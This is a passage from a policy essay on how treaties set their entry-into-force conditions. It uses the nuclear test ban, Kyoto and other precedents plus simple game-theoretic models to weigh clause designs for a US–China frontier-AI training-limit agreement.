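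India objected to this in particular, because it did not want the treaty and did not want other states' obligations to depend on its signature. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so India's refusal in August 1996 ended the talks there. Other governments took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. Article XIV was unchanged, so India could still block the treaty's entry into force.

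President Clinton signed on the first possible day, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recalls. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In late 2026 the position of the nine missing states was as follows:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed, never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
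| Signed and ratified, then revoked its ratification | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, as saying there were 179 "parties" after Tonga ratified. Strictly, these are contracting states, and only 35 of them are on the list. The other 144 ratifications do not change when the treaty takes effect.

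The number of ratifications can also fall. Russia ratified on 30 June 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026). Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* explains that Moscow wanted the same status as the United States, which had said during Trump's first presidency that it would not seek ratification. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* notes that at the 2025 conference on the treaty's entry into force, ratifications from nine listed states were missing, one more than at the previous conference in 2023.

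Several of the nine have reasons that depend on what others among them do. An older article by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, quotes an expectation that "China is likely to ratify if the United States does". Pakistan has long tied its decision to India's. Iran's representative told the treaty's preparatory commission in November 2026 that attacks on Iranian nuclear sites could delay entry into force further, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*. Under Article XIV, each of these disputes keeps the treaty from taking effect for any state, whereas under a count condition they would keep only some states out.

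The drafters foresaw that the treaty might be delayed. If it was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the ratifying states could ask the depositary to convene a conference, and could do so again in later years. But the conference can only decide, by consensus, on measures "consistent with international law" to speed up ratification, and it cannot remove a state from the list.

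The 2001 cocoa agreement had a better fallback. If states had not met the required percentages by a set date, the governments that had ratified the agreement, or agreed to apply it provisionally, could meet and put it into force among themselves, in whole or in part. A similar provision in Article XIV of the test ban treaty would have let the treaty's supporters decide in 1999 whether a ban without India was worth having. It would also have weakened the pressure on India to join, so those who wanted India included would presumably have opposed it.

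Testing has nearly stopped anyway. The Korea Times reports more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. The clause has therefore weakened the legal ban more than it has affected what states do. Most of the missing states are now restrained by a national moratorium, which a government can end when it likes. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. A Russian diplomat said a year later that it would be "too optimistic" to rule that out, Comănescu reports. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

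### The Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised states. It took effect seven years after it opened for signature, without the largest emitter of the time.

The negotiators had apparently made sure that no single government could use the share condition to stop the protocol. A state would have needed more than 45 per cent of the industrialised group's 1990 emissions to block it, and the group's largest emitter, the United States, had 36.1 per cent.

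In March 2001 the Bush administration announced that the United States would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol. The Clinton administration had signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, which had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining an agreement of this kind unless developing countries also took on commitments. Article 25 had fixed the emissions total used to calculate each industrialised state's share, so the American withdrawal did not reduce that total. The other industrialised states together accounted for 63.9 per cent of it, and the protocol needed ratification by states accounting for at least 55 per cent. It could therefore still take effect if other states accounting for up to 8.9 per cent also stayed out.

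| Who stays out | Share left | Can the protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | Yes |
| United States (36.1%) | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan (8.5%) | 55.4% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia (2.1%) | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia (17.4%) | 46.5% | No |

The protocol could no longer take effect without Russia, although its text did not name Russia. Japan could have blocked entry into force with only one modest ally.

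Japan and Russia both used this leverage to win concessions. In the 2001 negotiations, Japan won a generous allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests. Russia then had its own allowance nearly doubled, from about 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year, but still did not ratify. In May 2004 the European Union settled its terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said that this would help with Kyoto. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, which raised the ratifying states' share of the emissions counted from about 44 per cent to about 62. The protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

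The concessions are striking because the protocol required so little of Russia. Russia only had to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third when the Soviet economy collapsed, so it could expect to have unused allowances to sell. The United States, the most likely buyer, had refused to ratify, which gave Russia one genuine reason to hesitate. But much of what Russia gained came from being the last state whose ratification the others needed.

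Under a share condition, one state's refusal can thus give another the power to block the treaty, so a drafter should check who could block it after the most likely refusal as well as before. The Paris Agreement passes this test more easily because it counts emissions from the whole world. In the official figures, China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18. If both had refused, the remaining states could still have brought the agreement into force, but only with Russia, which had 7.5 per cent. China and the United States both joined in September 2016, and the agreement took effect two months later.

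### A ban without the nuclear-armed states

The 2017 nuclear ban treaty took nearly the opposite approach to the test ban. Its supporters knew that the states with nuclear weapons would stay away, and chose a condition for entry into force that did not require those states to join. In July 2017, 122 countries approved the General Assembly text, and Honduras met the condition in October 2020 by supplying the fiftieth ratification, according to TRT World's *Treaty banning nuclear arms to enter into force in January* (2020). Campaigners hoped that the treaty would stigmatise the weapons and so change behaviour even in states outside it, as they believed earlier treaties on landmines and cluster munitions had.

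When the parties opened their first review conference on 30 November 2026, 75 states had ratified and another 26 had only signed. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) reported that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend and that no signatory was breaking the ban. It also cited a report by the treaty's scientific advisers, who counted about 12,200 warheads worldwide and thought every nuclear-armed state's arsenal except Israel's was likely to grow or might grow.

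None of the 75 parties had nuclear weapons to give up, but the treaty still bars them from acquiring any or helping another state to build them. The stigma it attaches to nuclear weapons may also reduce arsenals slowly, and nobody can observe how large arsenals would be without the treaty. So far, however, supporters have obtained a binding text, which took three years and four months, without the reduction in weapons that some of them wanted.

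If the negotiators had required ratification by the nine nuclear-armed states instead of by any fifty states, the treaty would not be in force, and there would probably be no fewer warheads. The condition decided only whether willing states would be bound without the unwilling ones. Binding only the willing is useful if a duty does some good when only some states perform it. But if a duty is pointless or dangerous to perform alone, the same clause could bind a government to a promise it would regret.

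### Why states accept a condition

A government in that second position has a reason to want a high threshold. It would like to cooperate if enough others do, but not to be left cooperating alone. A condition on entry into force guarantees that it won't be, so it can ratify early at no risk, because it does not have to comply until enough others have joined.

*Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes such clauses, which it calls minimum participation rules, as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. It compares them to a "provision point", a term from research on how groups pay for things everyone can use. With a provision point, each person pledges money, and the organiser collects it only if the pledges reach a set total.

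A second explanation concerns free-riding, where a state benefits from other states' efforts but makes none itself. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (2000) argues that because no authority can force states to join a treaty or comply with it, an agreement must be "self-enforcing", meaning that each state must find that joining and complying serve its interests, given what the others do.

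Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, distinguishes prisoners' dilemmas from coordination games. In a prisoners' dilemma, each state does better by not contributing, whatever the others choose, so all end up worse off than if all had contributed. In a coordination game, each state wants to do what the others are doing, as with driving on the same side of the road, so no one has to enforce it. Barrett argues that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or to enforce cooperation, but find it relatively easy to coordinate.

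A treaty can combine a prisoners' dilemma with a coordination game. Barrett's example is a treaty whose parties restrict trade with outsiders. Cutting pollution may still be a prisoners' dilemma, but joining the treaty becomes a coordination game, because once enough states have joined, the rest prefer to join too. A participation threshold can have a similar effect, because each state then decides whether to be one of those whose consent brings the treaty into force, rather than just whether to contribute.

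Scott Barrett criticized the Kyoto negotiators for being preoccupied with targets and timetables and neglecting participation and enforcement. He warned that with narrow participation the protocol might not enter into force, or might achieve less than expected if it did. When he wrote this, 22 states had ratified and the United States had not yet refused to. His later book *Environment and Statecraft* counts the Montreal Protocol among the few environmental treaties that changed what states do.

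### Ten identical states

To see how the threshold works, suppose there are ten identical states. A state that cooperates loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. If *k* states cooperate, each of them ends up with *k* − 5, and each of the others with *k*.

A state gains 1 and loses 5 from its own cooperation, so cooperating leaves it 4 worse off, however many others cooperate. Without a treaty, then, no state cooperates and each gets nothing, although each would gain 5 if all ten cooperated.

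If the ten states instead write a treaty that takes effect only if all of them ratify, no state can do better by staying out. If the other nine have ratified, a state gains 5 by joining them and nothing by refusing, because its refusal stops the treaty. If another state has refused, it loses nothing by ratifying, because the treaty does not take effect. No state can free-ride, because the treaty never operates without it.

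Requiring every state on a list to ratify lets any one of them block the treaty. If each of ten governments wants to ratify but has a one in ten chance of failing to get the treaty through its parliament, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. For a list of 44 states like the test ban treaty's, even a 98 per cent chance for each state gives only about a 41 per cent chance that all of them ratify.

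So the ten states might prefer a threshold of six. With exactly six parties, each gains 6 − 5 = 1. None of the six regrets joining, because if one had refused, there would have been only five ratifications, the treaty would not have taken effect, and it would have gained nothing. But the four states outside the treaty gain 6 each. If one of them joined as a seventh party, its gain would fall from 6 to 7 − 5 = 2, so it stays out. A threshold of six therefore tends to produce exactly six parties.

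| States required | Gain for each party | Gain for each state outside | Total gain | Refusals the treaty can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 35 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 45 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | None outside | 50 | 0 |

The totals assume that exactly the required number join. A lower threshold makes it less likely that an accident will keep the treaty from taking effect, but it leaves more free-riders. It also creates a conflict that did not exist when all ten states were required, because every state would prefer to be one of the four that stay out. Each has a reason to wait for six others to join first, and if too many wait, the treaty fails. A threshold of five or fewer would be worthless here, since five parties would only break even.

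States that would like to free-ride can still agree to a clause that prevents it. In *Endogenous minimum participation*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) model this as a three-stage game in which the threshold is also decided. They find that states can settle on a binding threshold that brings in some of them but not all. In the example, a state has reason to agree because it would rather be certain of being one of several parties than free-ride on a treaty that nobody joins.

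### Where the model fails

The threat to let the treaty fail if too few states ratify may not be credible. Suppose that all ten states are required and nine have ratified. The treaty cannot take effect, but those nine could sign a new one that requires only nine, and each would gain 4. If the tenth state expects them to do that, it will refuse to ratify and collect 9. The same reasoning applies to the nine, and then to the eight. It stops at six, because if one of the six refuses, the remaining five would gain nothing by going on alone. Barrett argues more generally that a threat works only if those who made it would want to carry it out.

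The law of treaties allows the states that have ratified the test ban to conclude a second treaty among themselves with an easier condition for taking effect, but in thirty years they have not done so. That may be because their threat was real, or equally because most of them have no wish to test and would gain little from a ban that left out the states that might.

Real states also differ in how much they gain from cooperation. Suppose one of the ten cares less about the problem and gets only 0.3 from each state that cooperates. With all ten cooperating, it receives 3 and gives up 5, so it loses 2 and will refuse. The other nine gain 5 each, 45 in all, and could pay it 2 to cover its loss. But because it can block the whole treaty, it can ask for far more than 2. Russia was in this position in 2004. A count condition would let the others leave such a state out, while a named-state condition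 would let it demand a larger payment.

Payments of this kind also need enforcing. Barrett notes that under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries paid poor ones to make joining attractive, and that the hard part then became making sure the rich countries paid.

Some states matter more than others, which the example leaves out. Its ten states are identical, so any six of them supply six-tenths of the effort. But fifty of the world's states may contribute almost nothing to a problem that nine others cause, as with nuclear weapons. A share condition corrects for this if someone can measure the share.

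The last weakness is the model's legal assumption that the treaty collapses if one state leaves, which gives each state a reason to stay. This assumption is correct before the treaty enters into force, when a missing ratification does stop it, but normally wrong afterwards. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed to bring it into force. Once all ten states have ratified and the treaty has taken effect, one may withdraw, if the treaty allows it, and leave the other nine bound. The state that withdraws then gains 9 instead of 5, and each of the others drops to 4. The rule applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so negotiators who want the threshold to keep protecting the parties have to write that into the text.

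## Setting the condition for a frontier-AI agreement

Draft treaties on AI training cover the limits at length but include very little about what must happen before those limits bind anyone. One published draft would take effect once any two states ratify it. A later, much longer draft has no entry-into-force condition, although several of its deadlines run from the day it enters into force.

### What the published drafts provide

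The two-state condition comes from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Under its Article XIII, any state may sign before the treaty takes effect, and the treaty is also open for accession. It enters into force 60 days after the second ratification. A state that joins after that becomes a party on the thirtieth day after it deposits its instrument with the UN Secretary-General. The treaty takes some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but those needed 43 and 65 ratifications to take effect.

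Andorra and San Marino could therefore bring the treaty into force, which would be harmless but achieve very little. The clause becomes risky if the first two states have AI companies. Each party must prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 operations, for both civilian and military purposes, and must regulate those above 10^21. The draft makes no exception for existing systems. If France and Canada ratified first, they would have 60 days to stop their companies, universities and armed forces from using most of the best models on the market, while American and Chinese developers kept training larger ones.

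The clause also has a small drafting problem. Article XIII lets states consent by ratification, acceptance, approval or accession, but the 60 days run from the second "instrument of ratification". If one state ratifies and another accedes, they could disagree about whether the treaty is in force. A dispute over one instrument would rarely matter with a threshold of 50, but with a threshold of two it would decide whether the treaty binds anyone.

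In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that combines a training limit with an evaluation agreement. Developers who use more than a set amount of computation would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

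A treaty run by such a network works best among states that have an institute. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had one or something similar. China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did comparable work. If the treaty's entry into force depended on ratification by states with an institute, negotiators would first have to decide whether China had one.

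Scholefield and colleagues find that those who propose agreements often see a multilateral treaty as the ideal, though some think a treaty between two states is more feasible in the short term. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants the United States and China to join first, followed by the EU.

The longest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published in November 2025. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. Inspectors from both countries must be present at the facility and approve each monitored run in writing.

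MIRI's *Summary* covers the agreement's fifteen articles, and none of them deals with signature, ratification or entry into force. Yet several of the agreement's terms depend on the date it enters into force. Within 120 days of that date, each party must register any cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) and move it into a declared facility. The first review conference is three years after that date. The date also determines which models count as existing ones, for which the limit on further training is ten times lower.

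Without a clause on entry into force, the default rule in Article 24(2) of the Vienna Convention would require all the negotiating states to ratify. If the United States and China negotiated alone, both would have to ratify, which seems to be what MIRI has in mind. But if they invited 28 other governments to the talks and all thirty adopted the text, any one of them could delay its entry into force by not ratifying.

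A lawyer for one of the larger states might answer that the text implies the United States and China must both be parties, because the Executive Council cannot take a decision without both of its members, and that Article 24(1) allows the negotiating states to agree on their own condition. That is a reasonable argument for requiring those two, but it does not settle how many of the other 28 must ratify, and a government that wanted to delay the agreement could insist on all of them.

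The draft has no clause on accession, which would cause trouble because MIRI frames it as an agreement between two countries that others join later. Under Article 15 of the Vienna Convention, a state can accede only if the treaty allows it, if the negotiating states otherwise agreed to it, or if all the parties agree later. Unless the drafters add a clause, each new state might need the consent of every existing party.

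An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same 120-day deadline but a very different membership. All parties would meet in a conference with one vote each, and an Executive Council of 15 would have five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The council's quorum is two thirds and most of its decisions need a majority, so the ten elected states could meet and make most decisions even if no permanent member joined. The November 2025 agreement, by contrast, cannot operate without the United States and China. MIRI says the council is small because the agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve a change.

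MIRI sketches a path in six stages, which it calls hypothetical, and does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. The United States and China start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage they open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before major training runs. In the third they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and they adopt the agreement only in the fourth. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe and then building it. None of the early steps requires ratification, and by the fourth stage each government should know much more about the other's computing than it does today. The incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026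 looks like a modest start on the second stage.

### When a state is indispensable

A share condition might seem a neutral way to make sure that the states that matter take part. Negotiators can check in advance whether it does. Suppose that a treaty takes effect once the ratifying states together hold at least a share *q* of something, such as the world's AI computing, and that one state holds a share *s*. If that state refuses, all the others together can supply at most 1 − *s*. They fall short whenever 1 − *s* is less than *q*. The state is therefore indispensable when

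*s* > 1 − *q*.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the performance of large AI computing clusters in March 2025. China hosted about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

If the negotiators copied the figure of 55 per cent from the Paris Agreement, the condition could not be met without the United States, because all other states together account for only 25 per cent. The United States would meet the condition alone with its 75 per cent, so no other state, including China, would be indispensable. A treaty needs at least two parties, but the second could be any state, however small its share.

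| Share required | Possible without the United States (25% left)? | Possible without China (85% left)? | Do the United States and China (90%) suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 55% | No | Yes, the United States suffices | Yes |
| 80% | No | Yes, if others with 5% join the United States | Yes |
| 86% | No | No | Yes |
| 95% | No | No | No, others with 5% must join |

The treaty needs China only if the threshold is above 85 per cent. Above 90 per cent, it needs some third states as well as the two rivals. Negotiators who want to require both rivals but no other state must therefore choose a figure above 85 and no higher than 90 per cent.

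The width of that range is China's share minus the combined share of all third states, here 15 − 10 = 5 points. If third states built enough data centres to match China's share, the range would vanish, and any figure high enough to require China would also require some of them.

Five points is less than the likely error in the data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns that its dataset has low coverage. MIRI thinks that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China, and a tenfold range is a poor basis for deciding whether a treaty is in force. The register of chip clusters that MIRI's agreement requires would provide better figures, but the parties need not submit it until the agreement has taken effect. MIRI suggests that states use intelligence and voluntary disclosures to estimate chip holdings beforehand, which would help governments privately but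 would not give a depositary numbers to publish.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by agreeing on each state's share and writing it into an annex. Bargaining would then determine the shares, and 86 per cent would just be an indirect way of naming the United States and China. That can still be worth doing, because a government may find it easier to accept a formula than a clause that singles it out.

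### Models, people and chip factories

Besides computing, a treaty could count the notable models that each country's developers have released. To estimate how many researchers work at the frontier, MIRI counted the people named in publications about six models. It found 2,164 names for three American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3) and 544 for three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2).

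These six are far too few to measure national output, and MIRI left out Anthropic and xAI because they publish too little about their staff. But they show how much the choice of measure matters. Each country has half of the models, so any threshold above 50 per cent would require both countries. The United States has about 80 per cent of the contributors and China about 20, so a threshold based on contributors would require China only if it were above 80 per cent. A 55 per cent threshold would therefore give China a veto if the treaty counted models but not if it counted contributors.

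A count of models would also be easy to manipulate. A small model counts as much as the largest one, so a country could raise its share by releasing more small models. Somebody would also have to decide which models were notable. Computing power is harder to inflate because chips are expensive.

A third candidate is chip production, which MIRI regards as a good point of control because so few companies do it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. If the treaty credited all of that production to Taiwan, a condition requiring ratification by states with more than 10 per cent of production could not be met without it. But Taiwan could not ratify, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would be unlikely to join a treaty that treated it as one. MIRI points out that Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation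 Treaty without being a party, and accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. A similar arrangement could bring Taiwan's factories under an AI agreement. It would not be a ratification, though, so a condition based on shares of chip production would have to leave Taiwan out of the total or say how its cooperation counts.

### Where the chips are, and in which year

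The shares of 75 and 15 per cent describe where the machines are located. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's owner may be headquartered in another country, and its users may be somewhere else, because many clusters are available through cloud services. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies own 6 of the 10 percentage points located outside the two countries, and Chinese companies own 2.

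| Way of counting | United States | China | Others | United States indispensable above | China indispensable above | Range that requires both and nobody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 75% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 85% | Above 85%, up to 90% |
| By owner (illustration) | 81% | 17% | 2% | 19% | 83% | Above 83%, up to 98% |

Counting by owner instead of location makes little difference to China, but it takes away most of the influence of third states. A 95 per cent condition can be met without any of them if the treaty counts by owner, but not if it counts by location. A country that hosts large foreign data centres would naturally argue for counting by location.

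For a training limit, location is probably a better basis than ownership. The government where a data centre stands can send inspectors or cut the power, and the duties on chips that MIRI proposes apply to clusters within each party's jurisdiction. Private owners hold about 85 per cent of AI supercomputers, so a count by owner would largely depend on where companies choose to register. But a count by location could let a government gain a veto just by attracting data centres.

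The reference year matters even more.

| Date | China's share by location | China indispensable above |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2019 | About 20% | 80% |
| Start of 2022 | About 40% | 60% |
| March 2025 | About 15% | 85% |

If the condition were set at 70 per cent, China could block the treaty under the 2022 figures but not under those for 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* leaves open whether the peak in 2022 was real or an effect of missing data. A frozen reference year could therefore give a country a permanent veto because of a data error.

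A moving reference year, where the depositary uses the latest figures, avoids this but creates worse problems. Suppose the ratifying states reach 71 per cent in March but fall to 69 under new figures in June. Unless the clause fixes a single date for the test, the parties could disagree about whether they are bound. A moving year also works against restraint. If a state ratifies and then builds data centres more slowly, as the treaty would require, its share falls while the shares of states outside the treaty grow, and the treaty moves further from taking effect.

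On balance, a frozen year is safer. Negotiators can choose the most recent year for which they trust the data. They can then list the percentages in an annex, as Kyoto's negotiators in effect did when they fixed the emissions figures, and check that no state has an unintended veto.

### Four possible clauses

The table compares four clauses for a training limit. The figure of twenty states is arbitrary, and the shares are by location as of March 2025.

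| Clause | Who could block it | Could it bind the United States or China without the other? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | Either of them | No | That of the slower of the two |
| The United States, China and 20 others | Either of them, or other states if so many refuse that fewer than 20 remain | No | Slowest |
| States with 55% of AI computing | The United States | Yes, the United States | Fast if the United States is willing, otherwise never |
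| Any 20 states | No single state | Yes, either of them | Fast if small states are keen |

The clause based on 55 per cent of computing is the least attractive to the United States, whose ratification is most needed. Two thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty that could limit American developers while leaving China free to train whatever it liked. Raising the figure to 86 per cent removes that objection but introduces the measurement problems described above.

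If an agreement takes effect once any twenty states ratify it, it can bind a country whose rival has not ratified. A cautious government can protect itself by waiting until its rival is ready, or by arranging for both to deposit their ratifications on the same day. But then the United States and China each wait for the other, and the clause gives neither a reason to ratify first. The main advantage of a clause that names both countries is that either can ratify first without being bound before the other.

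It also lets each of them demand concessions in return for ratifying. China could make its ratification conditional on the United States lifting its export controls on AI chips, and Washington could ask for something in return. Russia benefited from this position over the Kyoto Protocol. The danger is smaller when the state that holds out also fears what the treaty is meant to prevent, since the delay would harm it too. If one government took the risks of AI much less seriously than the other, it could demand large concessions.

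Requiring twenty other states to ratify, in addition to the two named ones, does nothing to protect the United States or China from being bound alone. It would make the agreement look less like an arrangement between two great powers, but those two could be ready to stop training and still have to wait for the last of the twenty to ratify. If the negotiators want other states in from the start, they would do better to choose ones that supply what the agreement needs. The Netherlands is an obvious candidate because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea is important for the fast memory that AI chips use.

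Delay does more harm to an AI treaty than it did to most earlier treaties. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the negotiators set the limit at 10^24 operations and the treaty takes effect two years later, developers will be able to stay within the limit while building models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 operations when the text was agreed. After three years, the figure would be 27 × 10^24. Under MIRI's agreement, the body that could lower the limit would not exist until the agreement was in force, and under the 2023 draft the first review comes a year after entry into force. An entry-into-force condition that takes a long time to meet therefore weakens the limit, unless the text allows the negotiating states to lower it while they wait.

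The negotiators could add a deadline. If the United States or China had not ratified within, say, two years, the states that had ratified could meet and decide whether to bring the agreement into force anyway. Each would have to choose again for itself, because a state that ratified on the understanding that both rivals would join should not be bound by the others' vote.

### Starting with two states or with many

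The main reason to start with the United States and China is that most AI development takes place there. Together they host about 90 per cent of the computing in the figures above, and most frontier developers are in one or the other. The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough estimates from 2025, but on those figures China's participation makes the pause about four times as long, and no other single state could add as much.

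Two governments can also negotiate faster than fifty, and they can design inspections to address their specific suspicions of each other. MIRI expects almost all other states to follow, because the two are influential and members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. It would use sanctions only for states that needed a stronger incentive.

The weak point is how little power later members would have. Suppose France joins MIRI's agreement in its second year. American and Chinese inspectors could refuse a French training run above 10^22 operations. The two council members could amend the agreement by consensus, without a French vote, and either of them could stop France from buying chip-making equipment. France could send recommendations and might be invited to the council's discussions. MIRI says the council can expand and leaves its membership to negotiation, but the two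 founders would have to agree to share power they already held. A government in France's position might well prefer to stay out for as long as it could.

Starting with many states deals with this problem early. More governments would have a say in the text, as in the earlier draft with its conference of all parties, and so would have more reason to accept it. The agreement would also cover more of the supply chain from its first day and leave developers fewer places to move to escape the limit. But each additional government would bring its own demands, and most of these governments would have no frontier developers to restrict in return.

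Some researchers doubt that either approach can work soon. Scholefield and colleagues report arguments that a treaty is ruled out in the near term because states compete with each other, have different policies on AI and would have to go through a "painstaking process" of negotiation and ratification. According to these arguments, governments should instead strengthen existing bodies and non-binding commitments. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not exist. The disagreement is partly about timing, since the first two stages of MIRI's plan consist of such non-binding commitments.

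For a training limit, the best compromise is probably to name only the United States and China in the condition, but let every state negotiate, sign and ratify from the beginning. Japan or Brazil could then help decide who sits on the council and ratify early, knowing that the limit would not bind it until the United States and China had both joined. The condition would protect the two states with the most to lose from acting alone, and the wider negotiation would make other states less likely to refuse to join.

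An evaluation agreement, under which states share test results, does not need this protection. The protection might even harm it, since naming China or the United States as a required ratifier would let that country block the agreement from taking effect. According to Scholefield and colleagues, safety institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results under an international agreement, because an institute may only be able to run the most sensitive tests on models developed in its own country. Japan and Singapore could start doing that between themselves, and the 2023 draft's rule that any two ratifications are enough would work well for them.

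## Covering the time before the treaty takes effect

If a training limit takes effect only after both the United States and China ratify the treaty, neither country has to stop alone, but every developer remains free to train until the second of them ratifies. Earlier treaties give an idea of how long that might take.

| Treaty | Counted from | In force | Months | Growth if task length doubles every four months |
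|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Adoption, 12 December 2015 | 4 November 2016 | 11 | 6.7 times |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Opening for signature, 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 51 | About 6,900 times |
| Kyoto Protocol | Adoption, 11 December 1997 | 16 February 2005 | 86 | About 3 million times |

The last column concerns the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) both put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, task length would double nearly three times in eleven months, growing by a factor of 6.7 (2 to the power of 11/4).

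Only the first row can serve as a forecast, and only a rough one. METR, the research group that devised the measure, considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Multiplying 16 hours by 6,900 gives about 55 years of full-time work, and nobody knows how to test a system on tasks that long or whether the trend would last. Even the factor of 6.7 would fall to about three if the doubling time were closer to seven months, as it was between 2019 and 2025. The length of a task also doesn't show how dangerous a system is. The calculation does show that a limit chosen for one year's models may take effect when models are quite different, even if governments ratify the treaty as fast as they ratified the Paris Agreement.

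### What a signatory must not do

A state that signs a treaty must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, even before it takes effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention (UK FCDO, 1980), this duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. For a state that has ratified, the duty lasts only while entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The nuclear test ban treaty has still not entered into force after thirty years, so a state that ratified it could argue that the duty has lapsed.

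The duty is much weaker than a duty to comply. Lawyers often illustrate it with a treaty to hand over an object. If a state destroys the object after signing, the treaty can no longer be carried out. It is harder to say what would defeat a training limit in the same way. Suppose the imaginary state of Norland signs MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and before it takes effect lets a company train a model with 10^25 operations, ten times the limit. Other signatories could argue that nobody can undo the training and that the agreement exists to prevent such models.

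Norland could answer that the agreement expects such models to exist. MIRI put the number trained above 10^24 operations at 50 to 100 in mid-2025, and its draft limits their further training but does not require anyone to delete them. On the training limit alone, Norland probably has the better argument. It would have more trouble with Article I, which bars parties from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because that makes the agreement's purpose broader than enforcing the training limit. The clearest breach of Article 18 might be an act that made compliance impossible to verify, such as scattering a large stock of AI chips among hidden sites. Negotiators could reduce the uncertainty by listing in the text the acts they think would defeat the agreement's purpose.

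A signatory can also end the duty at any time. President Clinton signed the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, on 31 December 2000. On 6 May 2002, the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations arising from its signature. The UN still lists the signature, with the letter in a note. This "unsigning" required no reason, notice period or vote in Congress. A government that wanted one of its developers to begin a prohibited run could send a similar letter and allow the run the same day.

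### Applying the treaty provisionally

Governments that want a stronger duty can agree under Article 25 to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains how this works in its non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021). The UN General Assembly resolution that welcomed the guide, *Provisional application of treaties*, describes provisional application as "essentially voluntary and optional".

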